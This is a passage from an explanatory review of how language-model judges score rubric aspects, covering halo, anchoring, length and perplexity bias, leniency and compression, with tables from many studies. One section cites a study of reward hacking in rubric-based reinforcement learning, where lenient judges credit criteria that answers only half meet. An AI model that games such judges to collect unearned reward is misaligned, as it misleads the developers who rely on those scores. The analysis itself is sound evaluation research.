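Bannò and colleagues propose a test that a judge with pure halo can't pass. They compare the score for each aspect of an essay with the essay's average score, and check whether a scorer finds the aspects on which the writer is relatively strong or weak. In the example about autumn leaves, the human scores for answer B were 5, 2 and 5, so its detail is two points below its average. The judge with halo gave it 4, 4 and 4. This matches the human average, but that doesn't help the judge on this test because its scores don't show the weakness in detail.

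In this test, GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored ten aspects in separate calls. On several aspects they identified relative weaknesses better than a single human rater did, while the human was better at identifying strengths. The models' scores must therefore contain some information about individual aspects.

The reference scores were stricter than usual but still imperfect. Eighty people rated every essay, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 across aspects. The researchers kept the 12 raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model on every aspect, which raised alpha to between 0.41 and 0.58, and combined their scores into the reference. The single human rater in the comparison was one of these 12, which gave the human a slight advantage. The raters also had to score each essay as a whole before scoring the aspects, which may have introduced halo into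 the reference.

### When the aspects collapse

Aspect scores correlate most strongly with one another when researchers average them over many answers from models of very different ability. Much of this correlation reflects real differences in quality, because a model with 125 million parameters is worse than GPT-4 at nearly everything. The correlation is therefore little help in predicting how a judge will score two good answers with different faults.

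For single texts, the amount of halo depends on the judge. When all the judges scored the Brazilian essays with the same prompt, residual halo was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. Halo also depends on the texts and traits. In Sunkavalli's check, the judges' median was about twice as high on set 8 (long narratives) as on set 7, and both human raters also showed more halo on set 8. Hu and colleagues also found that an obvious fault, such as a contradiction, can lower every score at once.

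Asking for all the scores in one call probably contributes to the halo effect too. Feuer and colleagues used a single call, as did Sunkavalli in the main experiment, while the two studies whose judges best separated the aspects made a separate call for each one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made separate calls its standard method because of the halo found in earlier research. However, these studies also differ in their judges, texts and statistics, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of separate calls.

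A developer can test a new rubric before collecting human scores by having two judges from different companies score a few hundred answers of similar overall quality. If the first judge's detail scores correlate more with its own relevance scores than with the second judge's detail scores, the detail score is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Passing this test doesn't prove that the judges score each aspect separately, because the same overall impression may influence all of both judges' scores.

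## What makes aspect scores run together, and can it be prevented?

When a judge gives all its aspect scores in one call, the scores it has already written can make later scores more similar to them. Using a separate call for each aspect removes this influence, but other causes remain. A fault in the answer can lower scores for unrelated aspects, and the answer's length and phrasing or the rubric's layout can also make the scores alike.

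### Each score becomes context for the next

Answer C about autumn leaves, which includes travel tips, deserves a 2 for relevance and a 4 for detail. Suppose a judge's second score is a weighted average: 70% the score it would have given in a separate call, and 30% the score it has just written. If relevance comes first, detail gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2, or 3.4. If detail comes first, relevance gets 2.6. In either order, the gap between the aspects shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards an earlier number.

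Stureborg and colleagues looked for anchoring by having GPT-4 score the SummEval summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. GPT-4's coherence score therefore predicts 96% of the variance in its consistency score, so the second score adds almost no information.

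Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison is between GPT-4 and people. The best test would compare GPT-4's joint scores with its own scores from separate calls. In the weighted-average example, if a judge's separate scores for two aspects correlated at 0.315, a 30% weight on the earlier score would raise the correlation only to 0.62. Reaching 0.979 would take a weight of about 81%. A correlation that high could come from a judge that nearly copies its first score or from one whose overall impression determines both scores. The human correlation is low partly because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves little variation.

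In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues kept the judge and the summaries the same and changed only the order of the four aspects. They moved coherence from first to last and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores matched the experts'.

| Position of coherence | Kendall's tau with the experts |
|---|---|
| First | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.391 |
| Third | 0.359 |
| Fourth | 0.368 |

Agreement was lower in the later positions, which is consistent with anchoring. The drop was small, though, and agreement was slightly lower in third position than in fourth. Many current judges also reason before they write any score. That reasoning can cover all the aspects, so even the score for the first aspect may depend on the others.

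More recent models do react to a score already in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4, so it held no information about the text.

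Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points. With one judge on one task, the researchers also tried step-by-step reasoning and a warning to disregard the extra information, but neither reduced the shift.

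The earlier score in this experiment was for the text as a whole, whereas in joint scoring it is for a different aspect and comes from the judge itself. The size of the earlier score also made little difference. Adding the information changed the judges' token probabilities markedly, but changing the number below 4 did not, most clearly for GPT-4.1. The judges may have treated any low score as a sign that the text had already failed once. This differs from the weighted average above, where an earlier 1 lowers the new score more than an earlier 3 does. The experiment therefore shows that judges don't score independently of what is in the prompt, but it can't explain a correlation of 0.979.

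### Faults that lower unrelated scores

Hu and colleagues put one aspect in each prompt, so anchoring can't explain why contradictions lowered GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores in their damage tests. The effect on unrelated aspects depended heavily on the fault. These are some of the other kinds of damage among the 18, with the average fall in points:

| Damage | Aspect it should lower | Fall on that aspect | Fall on an unrelated aspect |
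|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon words | Simplicity | 0.80 | 0.07 (non-contradiction) |
| An invented extra sentence | Non-hallucination | 1.01 | 0.04 (grammaticality) |
| Wrong verb forms | Grammaticality | 2.97 | 0.97 (non-contradiction) |
| Wrong people or objects | Non-contradiction | 2.91 | 2.11 (grammaticality) |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 (grammaticality) |

GPT-3.5 could score some aspects separately. An invented but plausible sentence lowered the score for unsupported content and left the grammaticality score almost unchanged. But wrong names lowered the grammaticality score by more than two points, although the sentences were still grammatical.

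Confused definitions are an obvious possible cause, because papers define terms such as fluency differently and some definitions mix two aspects. Hu and colleagues therefore read about 300 papers and arranged 11 common aspects in a tree that shows which ones include others. For example, readability includes fluency and coherence, so damaging a text's fluency should lower its scores for both fluency and readability. They then wrote five versions of each definition, ranging from little more than the aspect's name to a description of all five score levels.

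The wording of an aspect's definition made little difference to GPT-3.5's scores, which suggests that it relied mainly on the aspect's name. Its scores for different aspects were somewhat more alike with shorter definitions, so detailed ones help a little. But even with detailed definitions, damage to one aspect of a text lowered its scores on unrelated aspects. The same happened when the researchers left the criterion blank. GPT-3.5 apparently penalized contradictions and bad grammar regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

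Instructions didn't stop aspect scores from running together either. When Hu and colleagues told the judge to rely only on the given criterion, the improvement was slight and unstable. They also tried having it list the relevant faults before scoring, check its evaluation against the criterion, or read the definitions of the other aspects. Each method helped somewhat, but none had a consistently significant effect.

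Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, also found that definitions add little. They compared prompts of increasing detail on eight datasets with 34 human-scored criteria. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo only to rate the quality of a response, its scores correlated with the human aspect scores at 0.414 on average. Naming the aspect raised the correlation to 0.468, and adding the definition and level descriptions raised it to 0.469. GPT-4 Turbo therefore reached most of this agreement without being told which aspect to score. Full rubrics helped some smaller models more, raising the correlation for Llama 3 8B from 0.294 with the name alone to 0.352.

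These judges are old, so it matters whether newer ones can give different verdicts on different aspects of the same answers. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 models that judge answers about images. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers on one aspect at a time, and the researchers mostly kept pairs in which each answer was better on at least one aspect. The models also received one aspect per prompt.

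Even the strongest judges, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got every aspect right on at most 32.8% of the open-ended pairs and 53.2% of the reasoning tasks. The low open-ended figure doesn't prove that judgments of one aspect influenced judgments of another. Each open-ended pair had 3.3 aspects on average, so a judge that was right 72% of the time on each aspect, with independent errors, would also get all of them right on about a third of the pairs.

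Two other measures in the study test more directly whether a judge separates aspects. Trade-off sensitivity counts how often a judge prefers different answers on at least two aspects when people also did. A judge with pure halo, which prefers the same answer on every aspect, would score zero. A judge that guesses would do quite well, so the second measure counts only conflicts for which both verdicts are correct. Xiong and colleagues found that open models were notably worse than proprietary ones at recognizing such conflicts. Judges fine-tuned on overall preferences also did poorly on separate aspects. Training on a single verdict per pair does not require a model to distinguish aspects such as clarity and completeness.

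### Length and familiar phrasing

Two aspect scores can also rise together because both depend on some surface feature of the text. If length is the only thing that two scores have in common, their correlation is the product of their correlations with length:

correlation between aspects = correlation of aspect 1 with length × correlation of aspect 2 with length

Suppose a judge's detail scores correlate with length at 0.8 and its relevance scores at 0.5. Length alone would then make the two aspects correlate at 0.40. If their actual correlation is 0.60, a partial correlation estimates how much would remain among answers of equal length:

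partial correlation = (0.60 − 0.40) / √[(1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.5²)] = 0.38

When an aspect concerns length, recent judges' scores follow word count closely. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them for verbosity and four other qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the 25 models, the judges' average verbosity ratings correlated with average word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at only 0.44.

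Much of this gap may be random error in the human ratings. The judges rated every answer, but the human scores were based on a median of 37 ratings per model, and their reliability for verbosity was only 0.31. By the square-root formula from the second section, human scores without random error would correlate with length at about 0.44/√0.31, or 0.79. The human correlation is also uncertain because there were only 25 models, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.08 to 0.73. The figures show that judges' verbosity ratings depend heavily on length, but they are weak evidence that people's ratings depend on it much less.

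A high correlation with length on one aspect also doesn't prove that length connects several aspects. Contreras found that the judges' ratings of responsiveness (how well an answer adapts to the user and engages with the request) barely correlated with surface features. Across single answers, the correlations with length, formatting and exclamation marks were at most 0.16 in absolute value.

Detail is a difficult aspect to score because length is partly a legitimate cue for it. Answer A about the leaves is longer than answer B because it contains more facts. A judge that only counted words would rank the two correctly, so its scores could correlate well with human scores on ordinary answers. But it would overrate an answer that makes the same point three times. A rubric can reduce this ambiguity by requiring specific facts and giving no credit for repetition.

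Edits can then test whether the judge follows that rule. The detail score should stay the same when an edit repeats information in new words, and rise when an edit replaces vague phrases with specific facts without adding words. When Hu and colleagues repeated information in new words, GPT-3.5's informativeness score fell by only 0.06 points. But it fell by only 0.11 when they deleted a whole sentence, so the small change after repetition doesn't show that the judge measured information well.

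Familiar phrasing is harder to notice than length. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)]

A perplexity of 6 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among six equally likely tokens. Stureborg and colleagues grouped the SummEval summaries by score and calculated the average perplexity of each group with an OpenAI model related to the judge:

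| Aspect | GPT-4 gave a 2 | GPT-4 gave a 5 | Experts gave a 2 | Experts gave a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

On every aspect, summaries with high scores were more predictable than those with low scores, whether GPT-4 or the experts scored them. The difference on fluency was about the same for both, which makes sense because garbled sentences are unpredictable as well as bad. On coherence, the difference was 2.81 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for the experts. GPT-4 also gave higher coherence scores to summaries of more predictable news articles, but the experts did not. Familiar language in an article doesn't make its summary more coherent, so this suggests a bias. It is less clear whether the predictability of the summaries themselves affected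 GPT-4's scores, since it may have recognized bad sentences and lowered its coherence score because of them.

Murugadoss and colleagues used perplexity in place of a judge's score. On SummEval, it correlated with the human aspect scores at 0.408 on average, compared with 0.376 for prompts with full rubrics. Perplexity was unavailable for the GPT models, so the two averages cover different sets of models and the small difference is not good evidence that perplexity works better. But a summary has only one perplexity, which can't distinguish its coherence from its relevance, and it still matched the human aspect scores about as well as the prompted scores did. On dialogue, perplexity did much worse, at 0.189 against 0.426. Familiar phrasing may therefore explain much of the overlap between aspects of news summaries, and much less of it elsewhere.

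### Rubrics with the same levels for every aspect

Research on human marking suggests that the rubric itself may encourage matching scores. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test taken by about 87,000 schoolchildren a year in Western Australia. Markers scored each story on nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7. The total scores formed three peaks, near 9, 18 and 27, because so many children got mostly 1s, mostly 2s or mostly 3s. About 55% of the children got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

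Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that each marker's overall impression of a story caused the matching scores. In a trial with 632 stories, they had nine markers score each story, with each marker scoring one criterion. The scores still matched across criteria. They conclude that overall impressions were not the main cause, but the trial doesn't fully rule them out. Every marker still read the whole story, and nine people can form the same impression of an obviously weak one. A language model that reads the same answer in several separate calls is even more likely to form the same impression each time.

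Aspect scores can match because the descriptions of the score levels overlap. At level 2, one criterion required a story "with a beginning and a complication", while another required "two or more connected ideas". A story that meets the first description will almost always meet the second. In a trial with 300 stories, rewriting the overlapping descriptions reduced the matching only modestly.

For the final rubric, the test developers dropped the grid, compared about 100 sample stories, and gave each criterion only as many levels as they could distinguish, from three for paragraphing to seven for vocabulary. The three peaks had appeared in five successive years, but they disappeared for three years with the new rubric. Humphry and Heldsinger attribute the matching scores mainly to the equal numbers of levels. If a criterion has more levels than markers can tell apart, the markers have to choose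 between some levels on other grounds, such as the score they gave on the previous criterion.

The new rubric also changed several criteria and took its descriptions from real stories, so the number of levels may not explain all of the improvement. The peaks are also an imperfect measure of halo. A marker who forms one overall impression can't give seven 3s in a row if some criteria have a maximum of 2, but could still give weak stories low scores and strong stories high scores on every criterion. The totals would then spread out more evenly even though the halo remained.

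Nearly all the rubrics for language-model judges in the earlier sections use the same number of levels for every aspect. It is not known whether this affects judges as it did the Australian markers, but a developer can reduce the risk with little effort by basing the level descriptions on real answers and checking that no level on one aspect implies a level on another. If nobody can explain how a 3 for clarity differs from a 4, three levels may be enough for clarity. The developer would then need to rescale the clarity scores before averaging them with the other scores.

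### What separate calls change

Sunkavalli's audit of the Brazilian essays has the most direct test of separate calls. The judges first scored the competencies jointly, as described earlier, with no room to write out their reasoning. Six of the cheaper judges then scored the same essays with one call per competency. Residual halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the main plan and treats it as exploratory.

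Random error also lowers the correlation between aspect scores, so a lower correlation doesn't always mean that a judge distinguishes the aspects better. In a joint call, a chance variation in the reply can move all five scores together, while in separate calls each score varies independently. In the previous section's invented example, residual halo was 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. If separate calls added 0.20 of independent error to each score, it would fall to 0.25/0.65, or 0.38, even though the judge's own impression influenced the scores as much as before. Sunkavalli's judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so random error may explain some of the improvement. Averaging several separate runs before calculating the halo would remove most of this error.

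Feuer and colleagues scored correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls on Arena-Hard Auto. The models' scores changed greatly, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers conclude that scoring the aspects together did not cause the very high correlations between them. That is probably right for rankings of models. But the models differed so much in ability that almost any method would have ranked them similarly, so the result doesn't show whether separate calls help when scoring single answers.

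*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made the comparison with three judges from 2026 on nine sets of texts. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored the same texts once with a call per criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The change affected many scores. Repeating an identical joint request changed 13.8% of Luna's verdicts, 7.4% of Gemini's and 12.1% of DeepSeek's. Switching between joint and separate scoring changed a further 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points. (Eight days passed between the two sets of runs, so an update to a model could have contributed.)

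Scoring the aspects jointly or in separate calls made little difference to accuracy. Of 27 comparisons between a judge's joint and separate scores, 16 were within the study's margin for equal accuracy, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a clear difference. In two of those four, separate calls were more accurate, by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to users' questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. In the other two, joint scoring raised exact accuracy on the ELLIPSE essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini.

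Luna's results on the essays suggest how joint scoring can improve accuracy for the wrong reason:

| Aspect | Exact accuracy, separate calls | Exact accuracy, joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 19.4% |

When Luna scored each aspect in a separate call, its essay scores were 1.28 levels too low on average, and it was much more accurate on cohesion than on the other three aspects. If scoring the aspects in one call draws the scores together, the harshest scores would rise towards the human level and the cohesion scores would move away from it. That would explain the changes in accuracy, but the accuracies alone can't confirm it, because Luna also became less severe overall. They do show that accuracy can improve on average while getting worse on one aspect.

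Scoring each aspect in a separate call costs less than the number of calls suggests. The study needed 5,003 separate requests instead of 1,021 joint ones, 4.9 times as many, but the bill was only 1.8 times as high for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as high for DeepSeek. Most of the money paid for the judges' reasoning and explanations, which they produce for each criterion under either method. Providers also charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. In this study, each request put the criterion before the answer, so only the general instructions qualified for the discount. Putting the answer before the criterion should extend the discount to the answer. If a judge returns only a number, the input makes up most of the cost, so the bill would rise more nearly in proportion to the number of aspects.

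A developer can run a small version of the damage test to find out whether separate calls are worth the extra cost. For example, the company with the chatbot could take 50 good answers, insert a factual contradiction into a copy of each, and score all 100 texts on relevance, detail and clarity, using 100 joint calls and 300 separate ones. If the contradiction lowers the clarity score by 1.5 points in joint calls and 0.3 in separate calls, the separate calls are worth paying for. If it lowers the score by 1.5 points either way, the judge penalizes contradictions even when it scores clarity alone, and the money would be better spent on a different judge.

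## Do judges give scores that are too high?

A judge can score each aspect separately and still score all of them too high. Researchers usually call this inflation, but they use the word for several problems, and correcting for the wrong one can do harm.

### Four meanings of inflation

The scores in these tables are invented. The first judge is lenient by a full point:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
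|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Judge | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |

Scores can also pile up at 4 and 5 without any leniency, because the answers are good or the rubric is easy to satisfy:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Judge | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |

The judge's average score is right, but the answer it rates lowest is not the weakest. A rubric that makes the top score harder to reach might help, but subtracting a constant from every score would not.

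Compression raises some scores and lowers others:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |

This judge scores weak answers too high and strong answers too low, so a developer who tested it on only one kind would think it was lenient or severe overall.

Average scores may also rise from one version of a chatbot to the next simply because the answers have improved. The judge's scores alone can't show whether that happened, but human scores for both versions can:

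| Average score | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Human raters, if the answers improved | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Human raters, if the answers did not improve | 3.1 | 3.1 |

### Judges that score above people

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, compared judges with an unusually large group of experts. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each explained which kinds of merchant are risky for a payment network and why. The same models and 26 payments professionals then scored all five texts out of 10 on aspects such as accuracy and completeness. The professionals didn't know which model had written which text. The judges scored 0.46 points higher than the experts on average, or about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In 23 of the 25 pairings of a judge with a text, the judge scored above the experts' average.

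Self-preference explains only a small part of the judges' high scores. According to the published scores, the judges rated their own texts 0.63 points above the experts on average, and the other models' texts about 0.42 points above. But the study used only five texts, and the experts rated all of them highly, with averages between 7.7 and 8.9, so it can't show how the judges would score poor work.

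For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and graded 302 answers from three models. An answer gains points for each positive criterion it meets and loses points for each error it makes that is listed in a negative criterion. The table compares the judges' scores with the human scores, in percentage points of the maximum score.

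| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Average size of the difference, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |

Four of the five judges scored answers too high on average, but every judge's typical error on a single answer was much larger than its average leniency. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the four but made the largest errors, because it scored some answers far too high and others far too low.

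The rubric's design also makes leniency more likely. The human grader wrote negative criteria only for errors they had found in the answer, so a judge can either agree with the human or miss the error, and every miss raises the score. A judge that made mistakes at random would therefore look lenient on these criteria. On a rubric with only positive criteria, a judge that overlooks things would look severe instead.

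Judges are sometimes lenient because they give full credit for partial success. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score how far an AI agent's actions expressed particular values, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each item. The judge matched human scores on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the human gave a 1. There were fewer than 90 disagreements, so this had little effect on the average score.

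*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for weak judges. Five judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: credit wrongly given | Medicine: credit wrongly withheld | Science: credit wrongly given | Science: credit wrongly withheld |
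|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five judges were lenient by this measure, which compares them with three stronger judges, not with people. The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from later training experiments by type of mistake. In the most common type (32.9%), the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. Rubric writers can avoid this by splitting such criteria in two.

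It is harder to tell whether scores are too high when every answer gets the maximum. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, had a judge score 120 machine-written classroom activities with a rubric for teaching materials. On two of the four criteria, alignment with the learning objectives and support for active learning, every activity got the maximum of 3. Twenty teachers also scored some of these activities, and active learning was the only criterion on which their scores showed a statistically significant difference between the three systems that had produced the activities, so the judge may have scored some activities too high on it.

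The judge's average totals (out of 11) for these activities were also 0.55 to 1.05 points higher than the teachers'. But the teachers' scores are a weak standard, because the teachers agreed with one another slightly less than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa was −0.016).

### Judges that score below people

Earlier sections described severe judges, such as those that marked down SummEval's fluent summaries and the one that scored learners' grammar a full point too low. Other judges show no clear tendency. In *FinTrace* (2026), which scores AI agents' work on financial tasks from 1 to 5, the judge's scores fell between those of two human raters.

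Whether a judge is too lenient can depend on its set-up. *iOSWorld* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a phone, using pass-or-fail criteria. A judge that assessed the steps separately gave an average score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. A judge that saw the whole sequence of actions was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69, a difference that could be due to chance.

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Sunkavalli's August 2026 essay audit, which covers the 977 Portuguese practice essays from Brazil and 1,400 English school essays. Each of twelve judges from four providers scored the Portuguese essays at least three times, so random variation between runs has little effect on the average scores.

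Each Portuguese essay gets 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a total of up to 1,000. The table shows how far each judge's average total was from the human reference, and how strongly its totals correlated with the human totals.

| Judge | Average difference, in points | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
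| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human reference. The harshest and the most lenient were 219 points apart, or 44 points per competency, more than a full step on the scale. Yet the correlations all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose its judge by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6 and get scores 147 points below the human ones.

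The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who marked the essays. If the markers were generous, the judges would look harsher than they are. But the 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the markers.

The reference scores for the English essays are more reliable, because two trained raters scored each essay. Eleven judges scored these essays, since the provider had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4 by then. The table gives the difference between the judges' scores and the raters' average as a percentage of each set's score range.

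| Essay set | Mildest judge | Harshest judge | Gap between the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.3% | −42.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | −4.4% | −26.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 | −23.9% | −38.9% | 0.8% |
| 8 | −1.1% | −24.5% | 1.0% |

Every judge scored below the human average on every set. On set 1, where scores run from 1 to 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 2.1 points too low. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, scored below the human raters by an average of 19% of the score range.

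A judge's severity also depended on the wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English instructions, the order of the judges from mild to harsh changed considerably (Kendall's tau was 0.56). Paraphrasing the Portuguese instructions changed the order only slightly (0.89).

Whether judges are lenient or severe may depend on who wrote the texts. They were lenient on the payment explanations, Arabic answers and classroom activities, which all came from recent language models, and severe on the essays, which schoolchildren and language learners wrote. Judges may overrate fluent text that resembles their own, or human raters may make allowances for students that judges don't. But the studies also used different rubrics, raters and judges, which could explain the results instead. To test this, researchers could have the same judges and people score students' and models' answers to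 the same questions.

### New versions of the same judge

A provider can change a judge's level by updating the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
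| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. They went in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so a developer can't assume that newer judges are stricter. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its average fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

Agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to change severity but not agreement. The judges ran on one company's hosting platform, so changes in the software that serves the models may have contributed to the shifts.

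### Compression and regression to the mean

Researchers often look for compression by grouping texts by their human scores and comparing the judge's average with the human average in each group. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. A perfect judge would produce a similar pattern, so this pattern alone doesn't establish strong compression.

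The reason is regression to the mean. Human scores contain errors, and an essay with a very high score is more likely to have had a lucky error than an unlucky one. If errors and true quality are both normally distributed, the average true quality of the essays with a given score is:

average true quality = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

Suppose the human scores have a mean of 3 and a reliability of 0.6. The essays that the human gave a 5 then have an average true quality of 3 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.2. A perfect judge gives them 4.2 on average, so it seems to score them 0.8 points too low. For the same reason, it seems to score the essays that the human gave a 1 too high by 0.8 points.

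The English essays allow a better test because they have two raters. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's scores but compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. In the example, the second rater would also give the top group 4.2 on average, so a perfect judge would show no difference, and any compression that remains comes from the judge.

The judges compressed scores on some essay sets but not others. On sets 1 and 7, all 11 judges became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays got better, with median slopes of −0.72 points on set 1's five-point range and −3.28 points on set 7's twelve-point range. Set 2 showed no compression, and the pattern reversed on set 8, the long narratives. The compression figures of 62 and 216 points for the Portuguese essays are therefore probably too large. Compression makes the weakest writers' scores too high and the strongest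 writers' scores too low, so adding the same correction to every score cannot remove it.

### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found compression in models' scores on a medical test. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock that shows ten past eleven, and the drawing is scored from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. The researchers had several models score 597 drawings at temperature 0. They selected about 100 drawings at each human score so that the extremes were well represented.

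GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it tended to score the worst drawings too high and the best ones too low. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0. Of the 100 with a human score of 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more strongly. Gemini gave a 3 or less, which this study counts as a sign of impairment, to 72% of the drawings with a human score of 4 or 5.

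Some of this compression towards the middle of the scale is unavoidable, because any error on a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high and any error on one that deserves a 5 must be too low. An image model that the researchers had trained on human-scored drawings faces the same limits. It made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's extra compression is moderate.

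Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognize extreme drawings but avoids extreme scores. Their figures support this at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2 of those that deserved a 1. It evidently distinguished the two groups but set too strict a standard for a 0. At the top of the scale, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 of those that deserved a 5. This looks more like an inability to tell the two levels apart than reluctance to give a 5.

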